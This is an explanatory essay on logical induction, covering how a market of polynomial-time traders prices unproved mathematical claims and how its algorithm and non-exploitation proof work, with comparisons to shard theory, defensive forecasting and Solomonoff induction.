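# Logical induction's market of traders as a way to combine competing heuristics and values

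## Betting prices as probabilities for unproved claims

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical and computational statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, which treats each statement as a stock in an imaginary market. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the day's share price is used as the statement's probability. Betting rules called traders place orders to profit from mistakes in the prices. A logical inductor is any sequence of daily prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Roughly, this means that no rule a computer can run reasonably quickly makes unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss.

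The construction is theoretical, and its inventors did not intend it for practical use. It is interesting because each trader may know only one small thing, yet the prices that none of them can exploit behave like the opinions of a careful mathematician. Some theorists of agency have since wondered whether a similar market could combine conflicting values as well as conflicting opinions.

### Facts that computation alone would settle

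Nobody has computed the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. The record stood at 314 trillion digits in June 2026, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). Someone who has to guess the digit will give each possible value a probability of about 1/10, as Yuan observed in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016). This is a strange sort of probability because the digit, unlike the result of a coin toss, could not have been different. The definition of π fixes it, and the guesser is missing only the calculation.

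Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of ignorance using a computer with an input wire and an output wire. An observer who knows the program may be unsure of the output because the input depends on an unseen coin toss, which can be settled only by looking at the coin. But the observer may also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and the observer has not done the calculation. In that case, thinking is enough to settle the question without any new observation. Uncertainty that computation alone could remove is usually called logical uncertainty. It also arises outside pure mathematics. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a software agent that meets an unfamiliar program and needs to assign degrees of confidence to what the program will do before any proof is available.

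Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow a probability of 1/10 for an unproved claim such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If A implies B, the theory requires the probability of A to be at most the probability of B. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be the claim about π. If B is true, it follows from arithmetic, so A implies B, and B must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If B is false, the same argument applies to "not B", so B must have probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem at least as far back as the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

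Someone who always obeyed the laws of probability would be certain of every logical consequence of what they already accepted, however remote. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, notes that requiring it does no harm in the cases for which statisticians first used probability theory. Someone comparing two hypotheses about a coin, with twenty tosses as evidence, can easily see all the logical relations. The requirement seems much less reasonable for a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and has to check Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p. Because the formula is a logical truth, the theory permits only certainty. Yet a student who starts out unsure and grows more confident with each completed row of the table is surely not being irrational.

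Ian Hacking opened a 1967 paper with a difficulty raised by the statistician Leonard Savage: a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. How best to describe such cases is still disputed. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, warns that "credence" is a theoretical term. On this view, the evidence against omniscience lies in what people say and do, such as admitting that they do not know the 12th digit of π or making a stupid move at chess.

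One repair is to apply the law about implication only once somebody has proved that A implies B. Hacking proposed a version of this, and the computer scientist Paul Christiano did too, much later. But this doesn't settle what probability to assign before there is a proof, and for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π there may never be one.

### Shares, prices and the Dutch book

Betting gives a definite meaning to the probability of an unproved claim. A reasoner who assigns a 10% probability to "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7" is willing to buy or sell, for 10 cents, a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. A reasoner whose prices are wrong can lose money, sometimes before anyone learns the answer.

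Suppose the reasoner charges 40 cents for a share in "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is even" and 45 cents for a share in "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is odd". A bettor buys one of each for 85 cents. One of the two shares must be worth $1, so the bettor makes 15 cents without knowing which one it is. If the prices were 60 and 55 cents, the bettor would instead sell one of each, collect $1.15 and owe $1. Only prices that add up to exactly $1 prevent such a profit. A set of trades that profits from inconsistent prices whichever way the facts turn out is called an arbitrage.

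Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees one party a net loss a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, if someone's betting prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees them a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955: if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had already made the Dutch book argument, which concludes from these guaranteed losses that degrees of belief ought to obey the axioms.

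The Dutch book argument has well-known weaknesses when applied to people. A person with inconsistent beliefs can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bookie clever enough to exploit them. And bets that guarantee a loss in one direction guarantee a gain in the other, so inconsistency might even be profitable. These objections matter little for logical induction, because nobody stakes real money and the reasoner is defined as a market maker that has to buy and sell at the listed prices. A guaranteed profit for some trader is a sign that two or more prices are inconsistent with each other.

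A much more important difficulty, which the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990, is that a bookie can guarantee a profit by knowing just one logical fact that the other party does not. Suppose a reasoner prices "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" at 10 cents, and a bookie has computed the digit. If it is a 7, the bookie buys a share and gains 90 cents. If not, the bookie sells a share and keeps the 10 cents. Since the digit could not have been anything else, the standard definition counts this as a guaranteed loss for the reasoner. The original Dutch book argument therefore still requires the reasoner to be logically omniscient.

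Knowing that every whole number is even or odd was enough to profit from the prices on "even" and "odd", but to profit from the price on "7", the bookie had to carry out the computation that the reasoner had skipped. It seems fair to blame the reasoner for the first loss but harsh to blame them for the second. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) therefore weakens the old requirement, asking only that no efficient algorithm be able to construct trades that exploit the prices indefinitely. This requires a definition of profit that applies while the facts are still unknown.

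### Proofs that arrive slowly, and worlds not yet ruled out

A guaranteed loss is a loss in every possible world, so the argument's conclusion depends on which worlds it counts. If it counts only the logically possible ones, omniscience follows. Pettigrew develops Hacking's suggestion to count the worlds that are "personally possible" for someone, meaning those the person has not yet ruled out. These may include impossible worlds, such as one where the axioms of arithmetic hold and there are only finitely many primes. Someone who has never thought about primes has not ruled out that world. On this account, the logic student is irrational only for accepting bets that lose in every world the student has not ruled out. Pettigrew keeps omniscience as a standard for ideal agents with no limits on computation or memory.

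Personal possibility depends on everything that can rule out a world for a person, including perception, testimony and reflection. Garrabrant and colleagues use a more mechanical counterpart, in which the only source of settled facts is the deductive process, a list of proved sentences that grows day by day and never shrinks. It resembles an official database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The process is slow, and a good reasoner should give high prices to sentences long before they appear on the list.

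A plausible world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in a way that is consistent, by Boolean logic, with everything proved so far. Boolean logic here means only the rules for words like "and", "or" and "not". For example, a world that makes a sentence true must make its negation false. But a world can violate a deeper fact about numbers until the deductive process has proved that fact.

In the earlier example, there may be a plausible world on the first day in which the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is neither even nor odd, and in that world the bettor has paid 85 cents for two worthless shares. The arbitrage becomes safe once the deductive process proves that the digit is one or the other, because the pair is then worth at least $1 in every plausible world. Worlds in which the digit is a 7 and worlds in which it is not can both remain plausible for an extremely long time. A price of 10 cents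 for a share in 7 therefore does not yet amount to a loss in every plausible world, so the reasoner does not need to be omniscient.

Valuing shares in plausible worlds also lets a trader profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine two sentences, φ and ψ, such that the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list of proved sentences, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least $10. This counts as a profit of at least $5, even though the shares will never pay out in cash.

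### Rules that catch one pattern, and parts that push towards an outcome

Arbitrage of this kind does not explain why 10 cents is the right price. A reasoner could charge 91 cents for "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 9" and 1 cent for each of the other nine digits. These prices add up to $1, so they leave nothing to arbitrage, but they favor 9 for no apparent reason.

The mistake shows up over many digits. Suppose the reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is a 9" at 91 cents for every late digit, and a trader sells a share each time. If roughly one late digit in ten is a 9, the trader collects 91 cents on every sale and pays out $1 on about one in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues state that a logical inductor comes to price such sentences near 10 cents if late digits of π are hard to predict. If some quick method could predict them, a trader using it would push the prices away from 10 cents.

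The selling rule is a heuristic that catches only one pattern. Another rule might compare the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. That rule works for any sentence, regardless of what the sentence means or whether it is true. A third might apply only to sentences of the form "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even" and count the ones. In logical induction, a trader is any rule that each day turns the history of prices into orders to buy and sell shares. An algorithm sets the day's prices in response to the traders' orders. Once the prices reflect a pattern, traders can no longer profit by betting on it.

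As well as small, narrow opinions, an agent may contain small, narrow value-like components, which push its behaviour towards some outcome whether or not they are agents themselves. The best-known account of such components is shard theory, a research programme that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started to explain how training shapes what a learner values. The *Shard Theory* page on the community forum LessWrong describes a shard as a computation in a neural network, biological or artificial, that steers behaviour and is active only in certain contexts. Reward strengthens the circuits behind a shard, making the shard more likely to activate again in similar circumstances.

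The standard example is a baby who drinks some juice. The taste of sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever led the baby to the juice. In time the baby develops a "juice shard" that activates in situations like those where juice was available before. In *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, a critical summary from December 2022, LawrenceC stresses that shards need not be agents. Many may be little more than reflexes, though some pursue a goal more strategically. A shard for staying healthy might steer someone away from a sweet shop so that the shard for sweets is never activated.

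Shard theorists say that active shards make "bids" for plans, but this process only loosely resembles a market. According to LawrenceC, the theory does not specify what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine into an action. It also does not define a shard precisely or give a procedure for finding one in a given agent, and LawrenceC doubts that shards are the right level of analysis.

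Logical induction specifies exactly how the orders of many narrow traders combine into one set of prices, while shard theory is vague about how shards combine. But logical induction's traders bet on sentences, and a steady supply of proofs shows which traders were right. When a shard for sweets and a shard for health conflict, it is not obvious what would take the place of a proof. The questions are then how a market makes one sensible set of prices out of rules that each contain so little information, and whether a market could do the same for values.

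## How a logical inductor sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by writing an algorithm that produces one. Each day, the algorithm takes orders from a growing set of traders and searches for prices at which their combined orders can gain almost nothing, however the facts turn out. The orders and prices depend on each other, and much of the construction deals with this circularity.

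### Orders written as formulas

A trader can't submit a plain order such as "buy four shares", because whether that is a good order depends on a price that nobody has set yet. It submits a trading strategy instead. For each sentence it trades, the strategy contains a formula for the number of shares to buy, and a negative number means a sale. The formula can draw on the whole history of prices, including the prices still to come that day. In symbols, a trading strategy for day n is

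T = ξ₁ · (φ₁ − p₁) + … + ξₖ · (φₖ − pₖ)

Here φ₁, …, φₖ are sentences, p₁, …, pₖ are their prices on day n, and ξ₁, …, ξₖ are the formulas. Each bracket means "buy one share and pay the day's price". Every trade is therefore worth zero at that day's prices, and a trader gains only if the shares turn out to be worth more than they cost.

For the rule that compares a sentence with its double negation, the formula for the sentence is the price of the double negation minus the price of the sentence. The formula for the double negation is the same difference with the sign reversed. If the sentence costs 40 cents and its double negation costs 45 cents, the rule buys 0.05 shares of the sentence and sells 0.05 shares of the double negation. If the gap were twice as wide, it would trade twice as many shares.

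A trader is a sequence of such strategies, one for each day. Garrabrant and colleagues count a trader as efficient if a computer program can write down its strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. Traders therefore get more computing time as the days pass, but the increase is small compared with the time that the problems they bet on can require. The choice of polynomial time is partly for mathematical convenience. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would allow a faster inductor that misses more patterns.

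### What counts as exploiting the prices

A trader's net worth depends on which sentences are true, so Garrabrant and colleagues calculate it separately for each plausible world. Net worth in a given world is the value of the trader's shares in that world, plus the cash it has received, minus the cash it has spent.

*Logical Induction* gives an example in which a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. These trades cost $2.47 overall. Once the deductive process has proved that 1 + 1 = 2, the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the three it sold. It is then $1.53 ahead in plausible worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is false and 53 cents ahead in those where it is true. Before the proof arrives, there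 may be a plausible world in which all three bets lose and the trader is down $6.47.

A trader exploits the prices if the set of all such valuations is bounded below but not bounded above. The set covers every day, and for each day every world that is plausible on that day:

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day n }

The trader's losses never exceed some fixed amount on any day in any plausible world, but its gains have no upper limit.

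Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 1,000. Until then, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost all the money it has spent, which is at most $500. From day 1,000 onwards, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so every share is worth $1, including the old ones. By day 10,000 the trader has made $5,000. It exploits the prices because its losses can never exceed $500, while its gains keep growing by 50 cents a day.

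The lower bound rules out traders that make money by taking ever larger risks. For example, a trader could buy 10 shares when a price is low and sell them when it is high, then do the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, making a profit each time. But the amount at stake between buying and selling grows without limit, so no fixed sum covers the possible losses, and this trader does not count as exploiting the prices.

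To exploit the prices, a trader must have limited losses in every plausible world, but it needs unlimited gains in only some of them. Suppose that the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, and that its price sinks towards zero. A trader can buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on, without ever spending more than $1. The sentence is always true in some plausible world, and there the total value of the trader's shares grows without limit as it keeps buying. The trader therefore exploits the prices, even though the axioms never prove the sentence.

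By definition, every logical inductor meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficient trader exploit the prices, given a particular deductive process. The criterion does not mention the laws of probability or patterns among sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues use this criterion alone to derive how logical inductors handle both.

### A sentence about its own price

The formulas in a trading strategy have to be continuous, so a tiny change in a price can make only a tiny change in an order. Garrabrant and colleagues ensure this by allowing only operations that preserve continuity. A formula can add and multiply prices and fractions, take the larger of two numbers, and divide only by numbers that are at least 1.

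A jump would cause trouble with a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. Arithmetic can express such a sentence, because an algorithm computes the prices and arithmetic can describe algorithms. Kurt Gödel used the same technique to write a sentence about its own provability. A share of the sentence is worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise.

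A trader could buy one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. It would gain 51 cents at a price of 49 cents, and 50 cents at a price of 50 cents. It would trade at every price and never lose, so an algorithm that has to set a price would have no defence against it.

A continuous trader has to switch from buying to selling gradually as the price rises. It might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and shift steadily from one to the other in between. Its order must be zero at some price in that range, in this case exactly 50 cents. The sentence is false at that price, so selling it would be profitable, but the trader doesn't trade. In effect, it can read prices only to a limited precision.

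For any fraction p between 0 and 1 and each day n, there is a sentence χₙ that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n converges to p as n grows.

To see why, let p be 80 cents and suppose that these prices kept falling to 75 cents or less. The sentences on those days would be true, so a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make at least 25 cents, and start again. It would exploit the prices without ever risking more than about a dollar. If the prices kept rising to 85 cents or more, the sentences on those days would be false, and a trader could profit by selling. In a logical inductor the price therefore ends up so close to 80 cents that efficient traders can't predict whether it will be above or below. The proportion of these sentences that have been true so far keeps coming back to 80%.

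Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, the person will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Growing confident in the claim gives the person a reason to doubt it, and vice versa. Their opinion swings back and forth until it is too close to 80% for them to guess what the scanner will show.

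### MarketMaker: prices that leave nothing to gain

The simplest interesting market has two traders and one claim. Each trader starts with a wealth of $1 and has a fixed belief about how likely the claim is, 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Each orders this many shares:

wealth × (belief − price)

At a price of 50 cents, the first trader would buy 0.4 shares and the second would sell 0.2, so someone else would have to supply the other 0.2. At a price p, the two orders add up to 1.2 − 2p, which is zero when p is 0.60. At that price, the first trader buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3. One trader's gain equals the other's loss, so their combined profit is zero whether the claim is true or false.

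MarketMaker, the first of the algorithm's three subroutines, does this for any single trader and any finite number of sentences. (The other two subroutines merge all the traders into one, so a single trader is enough.) It can't deal with the sentences one at a time, because the order for one sentence may depend on the prices of all the others. The proof that suitable prices exist uses a map that adjusts every price at once:

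new price of φ = max(0, min(1, old price of φ + shares of φ ordered at the old prices))

The map raises a price if the trader would buy at that price and lowers it if the trader would sell (Fletcher 2017, *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*). The maximum and minimum keep the result between $0 and $1. Adding a number of shares to a price is odd, as Garrabrant and colleagues admit, but it works.

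The prices of k sentences are a point in a k-dimensional cube, and the map sends each point in the cube to a point in the same cube. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, every continuous map of this kind leaves at least one point unchanged. The map is continuous because the traders' orders change continuously with prices, which is the other reason for banning jumps in the orders.

At a fixed point, the trader either places no order for a given sentence, buys at a price of $1, or sells at a price of zero. Buying gains nothing because a share is worth at most $1, and selling gains nothing because the trader gives the share away. So the trader cannot gain in any world, plausible or not.

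For the pair of traders above, the map sends a price p to 1.2 − p, and the fixed point is 0.60. Applying the map repeatedly does not find this point. Starting from 0.50, for example, the price alternates between 0.70 and 0.50 forever. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but does not provide a way to find it. MarketMaker therefore uses brute force, testing every possible list of fractional prices against every combination of true and false for the sentences.

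Because the exact fixed point may not consist of fractions, MarketMaker accepts the first list of prices at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. This limit is 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and less than a tenth of a cent on the tenth, so the trader gains at most $1 in total.

MarketMaker does not use proofs to check which sentences are true, because its guarantee covers every combination of true and false, including impossible ones. Its prices can therefore be ridiculous. If the only trader will buy a share of "1 + 1 = 3" at any price, MarketMaker will set the price at $1. The trader overpays and gains nothing, as guaranteed, but $1 is a terrible estimate of the probability that 1 + 1 = 3. Sensible prices require a way to stop such a trader from placing orders forever, and other traders with better estimates.

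### Budgeter: a limit on losses

The second subroutine, Budgeter, takes a trader and a budget b, which is a whole number of dollars, and changes the trader's orders just enough to prevent it from losing more than b in any plausible world. For each world that is still plausible, Budgeter works out how much money the trader has left, which is its budget plus its gains and losses so far as valued in that world. It compares this with the amount that the day's order could lose in the same world. If the trader has $0.60 left and the order puts $1.20 at risk, Budgeter halves the order. In general it multiplies the order by

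the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of 1 / max(1, possible loss ÷ money left)

If the trader can afford its order in every plausible world, this number is 1 and the order goes through unchanged.

If on any day a trader's original orders would have used up its whole budget in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter also replaces all the trader's orders on later days with zero. Orders are trimmed only when they would otherwise break the budget, so a trader with a given budget has its orders trimmed at most once, on its last day in the market.

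Proofs enter the algorithm through Budgeter, whose calculations depend on which worlds are plausible. Suppose a trader buys a share of an unproved sentence for 60 cents. Until the sentence is settled, it is false in some plausible world, and the trader loses the 60 cents there, so Budgeter counts them as lost. A proof of the sentence rules out every such world, and the trader gets back its 60 cents plus a gain of 40 cents. A trader that sold the share for 60 cents had 40 cents at risk, and the proof makes that loss permanent.

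The trader that always buys "1 + 1 = 3" must now stop when it has used up its budget. At a price of $1, it loses a dollar per share in every world where the sentence is false.

### TradingFirm: every trader at once

The third subroutine, TradingFirm, combines all efficient traders into the single large trader that MarketMaker needs. To list the efficient traders, it pairs every program with every polynomial, because there is no general way to tell whether a program runs in polynomial time. On day n, it runs each pair's program for at most the number of steps that the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid trading strategy by then, it places no order that day. The resulting list includes all efficient traders and only efficient traders.

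Trader k joins the market on day k. TradingFirm uses Budgeter to make a copy of it for each budget, $1, $2, $3 and so on, and gives the copy with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The third trader on the list, with a budget of $2, has a weight of 1/32. TradingFirm's order is the weighted sum of all these orders:

Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × (order of trader k with budget b)

A computer can calculate this sum even though it has infinitely many terms. Only the first n traders are active on day n, and each could have lost only a limited amount even if every bet had gone wrong. All copies of a trader with budgets above that amount therefore place identical orders, so TradingFirm can add up their weights in one step.

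The weights also limit the firm's losses. A copy of trader k with budget b loses at most b dollars, which costs the firm at most 2^(−k−b) × b dollars. These limits add up to $2 over all traders and budgets. The firm can therefore include every efficient trader, however reckless, and never be down more than $2 in any plausible world.

Each day, the full algorithm runs TradingFirm on the past prices to get the combined trading strategy, then runs MarketMaker to find prices at which that strategy can gain almost nothing. It adds the new prices to the history that TradingFirm uses the next day.

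### Why no efficient trader exploits the result

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that some efficient trader exploits these prices. This trader is on TradingFirm's list, say in position k. If it starts trading on day k instead of day 1, it misses only the trades before day k, which changes its net worth by a limited amount, so it still exploits the prices.

By the definition of exploitation, its losses are limited. There must be some whole number b such that it never loses as much as b dollars in any plausible world. Budgeter leaves the copy with that budget alone, so the copy places exactly the same orders as the original. Inside TradingFirm the copy has weight 2^(−k−b), and the other copies together lose the firm at most $2. In every plausible world, therefore,

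firm's net worth ≥ 2^(−k−b) × trader's net worth − 2

The trader's net worth has no upper limit. The weight may be minute, but it is a fixed positive number, so the firm's net worth has no upper limit either. Yet MarketMaker chose the prices so that the firm gains at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … dollars, which is never more than $1. This is a contradiction, and so no efficient trader exploits the prices. (The inequality also puts a ceiling on what each trader can earn, though for most traders it is a very high one.)

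The argument holds whatever knowledge is built into the traders, because it requires only a list that contains all of them, a limit on each one's losses, weights with a finite sum, and a way to choose prices against a single continuous trader.

### What happens to the traders' wealth

In the market with two traders, the first bought 0.3 shares from the second at 60 cents, for 18 cents in all. If the claim proves true, the shares are worth 30 cents. The first trader's wealth rises to $1.12 and the second's falls to $0.88. Suppose a similar claim then comes up and both traders keep their old beliefs. Their orders now cancel at

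(1.12 × 0.9 + 0.88 × 0.3) / (1.12 + 0.88) = 0.636

so the price is 63.6 cents. Had the first claim been false, the price of the second would have been 54.6 cents. With traders of this kind the price is always the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, and each result shifts it towards the trader that did better.

Successful traders in a logical inductor make only limited profits. A trader that exploited the inductor would grow rich without limit, and the proof has just shown that no efficient trader does so at these prices. If one claim after another proves true, the first trader can never win more than the $1 that the second trader started with. As the first trader's share of the wealth grows, the price climbs towards the 90 cents that trader thinks each claim is worth, so it buys less and less. If such claims are true every time, 90 cents is still too low, but correcting that would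 take another trader with a higher belief.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives trader k with budget b the same weight, 2^(−k−b), on every day on which it trades, whatever its record. Greater wealth only loosens the cap that Budgeter places on the trader's orders, so it makes no difference if those orders were nowhere near the cap. The price in the example moved because both traders' formulas multiply their orders by their own wealth. Other traders can use different formulas.

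Suppose instead that each trader orders (belief − price) shares regardless of its wealth. Both traders have the same weight and a budget of $1, and every claim proves true before the next one comes up. For the first eight claims, the price stays at 60 cents and the second trader loses 12 cents per claim, or 96 cents in total. On the ninth claim, Budgeter trims the second trader's order to fit its remaining 4 cents, and the price rises to about 74 cents. From the tenth claim on, the second trader has no money left and the price is 90 cents. The market still learns from its mistakes, but abruptly, when a budget runs out. In the full algorithm the change would be more gradual, because copies of the second trader with larger budgets would keep trading for longer at smaller weights.

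### An earlier method: defensive forecasting

Garrabrant and colleagues present their market as an extension of work by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, who in 2012 used similar mechanisms in a learning algorithm that bets on events. The way MarketMaker finds prices has an older relative in statistics. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, described a game with three players. On each round a forecaster announces a probability p that some event will happen, a sceptic bets at those odds, and reality then reveals the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the sceptic buys S(p) tickets at a price of p, the sceptic's capital changes by

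S(p) × (y − p)

The forecaster knows the function S before choosing p, but doesn't know y. If S is continuous, the forecaster can prevent the sceptic's capital from ever growing. If S(p) is zero for some p, the forecaster announces that p and there is no bet. If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces 1, and if S is negative everywhere, the forecaster announces 0. A continuous S must fall into one of these three cases. MarketMaker's problem is the same when there is only one sentence to price, with the combined trader in place of the sceptic.

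With one event at a time, the forecaster needs no fixed point theorem, because it can find a zero of S by repeatedly halving the interval between 0 and 1. In a follow-up, *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues called the earlier result mathematically trivial and extended it to forecasts of many quantities at once, using the Schauder–Tikhonov theorem, which generalises Brouwer's. The solution takes the same form as MarketMaker's. Either the sceptic doesn't bet, or the forecast is at the edge of the permitted range and the sceptic is betting on something beyond it. The idea has earlier roots in a lemma of Levin's about tests of randomness, from which *Predictions as statements and decisions* obtains forecasts of the same kind.

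The statistician Philip Dawid defined a counterpart to the self-referential sentence, a sequence in which the event happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5, so every forecast misses in a predictable direction. Vovk and colleagues pointed out that defensive forecasts for this sequence converge to 0.5, where an observer who reads the forecasts to a limited precision can't detect the error. A forecaster facing sceptics with discontinuous strategies can choose its forecasts partly at random. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) showed that this version follows from the continuous one if the forecaster first smooths out the jumps in the sceptic's moves.

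In the 2005 game, the outcome is revealed at the end of every round. In logical induction, a proof may take thousands of days or never come. MarketMaker can still work in the same way, because its prices are safe whatever the outcome. But the delay affects the accounts, so Garrabrant and colleagues have to value every bet in all the plausible worlds and let Budgeter hold back the money at stake.

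Defensive forecasting is also closely related to methods for combining the advice of several experts. In *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*, Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues compared it with one such method, the Aggregating Algorithm, and found that the two lead to identical procedures in the standard setting, despite their different origins. They also considered experts whose advice depends on the decision the learner is about to make. Traders in a logical inductor are in a similar position, since their orders depend on prices the algorithm has yet to choose.

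The quality of the forecasts depends on what the sceptic bets on. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives an example in which the only requirement is that the average forecast match the average outcome. The defensive method then repeats the previous outcome, so it forecasts certain rain after every rainy day. After T rounds the two averages differ by at most 1/T, which is close to the best that any method can achieve. The forecasts are excellent by that measure, but they would be a poor guide for planning a day outdoors.

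Vovk and colleagues had met the same problem. They split the sceptic's capital into two accounts, one betting that events would happen more often than forecast and the other that they would happen less often, each with stakes in proportion to its capital. The forecaster could avoid losing to this sceptic by forecasting only 0 and 1. The researchers then gave the sceptic many narrow tests, each checking for errors among forecasts close to one value. On 1,000 simulated coin tosses, the resulting forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, a standard formula that estimates a probability from the frequency so far. When they added 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones, the forecasts fell fairly quickly and then rose again, pausing around 0.5. TradingFirm acts as a sceptic that uses every test an efficient trader can carry out.

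## The case for pooling many small heuristics in one market

Most of the tests that TradingFirm combines are extremely narrow. Under the heading "Keep the experts small", Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that this is part of why their method works. A trader reads the combined prices, which already reflect the other traders' contributions, and places an order only where it finds one particular flaw, without having to predict anything about the world.

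The rule that compares a sentence with its double negation can make money without using the sentence's meaning. In the earlier example, with prices of 40 and 45 cents, its two trades bring in a quarter of a cent. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the holdings cancel out and the money is safe at once. Similarly, an auditor can notice that two columns in a company's books should match without knowing what the company sells.

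Suppose the rule checks a new sentence every day and always finds a gap of at least 5 cents. It then gains at least a quarter of a cent a day forever and never risks a loss, so it exploits the prices. In a logical inductor, the gaps must therefore shrink towards zero as the prices come to reflect the pattern. The gain on each trade is the square of the gap, so at half a cent the rule earns only a hundredth of what it earned at 5 cents.

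The algorithm has to rely on rules like this because it receives no information about what the sentences mean. If someone numbers the basic sentences of arithmetic, the deductive process provides only reports such as "number 8,517 is false" or "at least one of numbers 92,305 and 19,666 is true". Garrabrant and colleagues find it remarkable that these reports alone can lead to accurate prices for every arithmetical claim. Each trader contributes one regularity among the numbered sentences, and the prices have to fit all of them at once.

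### Experts that have to predict everything

Most methods of combining experts ask each expert to forecast every event. They then average the forecasts, giving more weight to experts with better records. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, showed that a simple betting market does exactly this. Their bettors follow the Kelly rule, which means that they stake whatever amount maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. As in the earlier two-trader market, the price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If the event happens, each bettor's wealth changes by a factor of

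belief / price

and if it doesn't, by a factor of (1 − belief) / (1 − price). Bayes' law changes the probabilities of rival hypotheses by the same factors.

If the two traders in that market, with $1 each and beliefs of 0.9 and 0.3, follow the Kelly rule, the price is still 60 cents, but they stake more. If the claim proves true, the first trader has $1.50 and the second has 50 cents, so the price of the next such claim is 75 cents. A statistician who began with even odds between the two beliefs would reach the same figure.

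Beygelzimer and colleagues also compared the market with its best bettor. They measured error by log loss, which adds up ln(1/p) over all the events, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If L is the market's loss, Lᵢ is the loss of bettor i, and wᵢ is that bettor's initial share of the wealth, then

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

If 100 bettors start with equal wealth, the market's total loss never exceeds the best bettor's by more than about 4.6, no matter how long the betting lasts or whether an adversary chooses the outcomes. In a simulation of 100 bettors with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs about the probability of an event, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds. By then, the richest bettors were those with beliefs near two-thirds. This shift in wealth brought the market's estimate close to the observed frequency without any bettor's belief changing.

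Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, applies the same idea to every computable predictor. It forecasts the next bit in a sequence of zeros and ones. Its experts are programs that each assign probabilities to the whole sequence, and an expert's initial weight halves with every extra bit in its description. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it converges to the correct predictions on all computable patterns, and a mixture of this kind meets that standard. No computer can run the method exactly, but Garrabrant and colleagues regard it as the right comparison for logical induction because it is a theoretical ideal whose basic approach has proved useful in practical statistics and machine learning.

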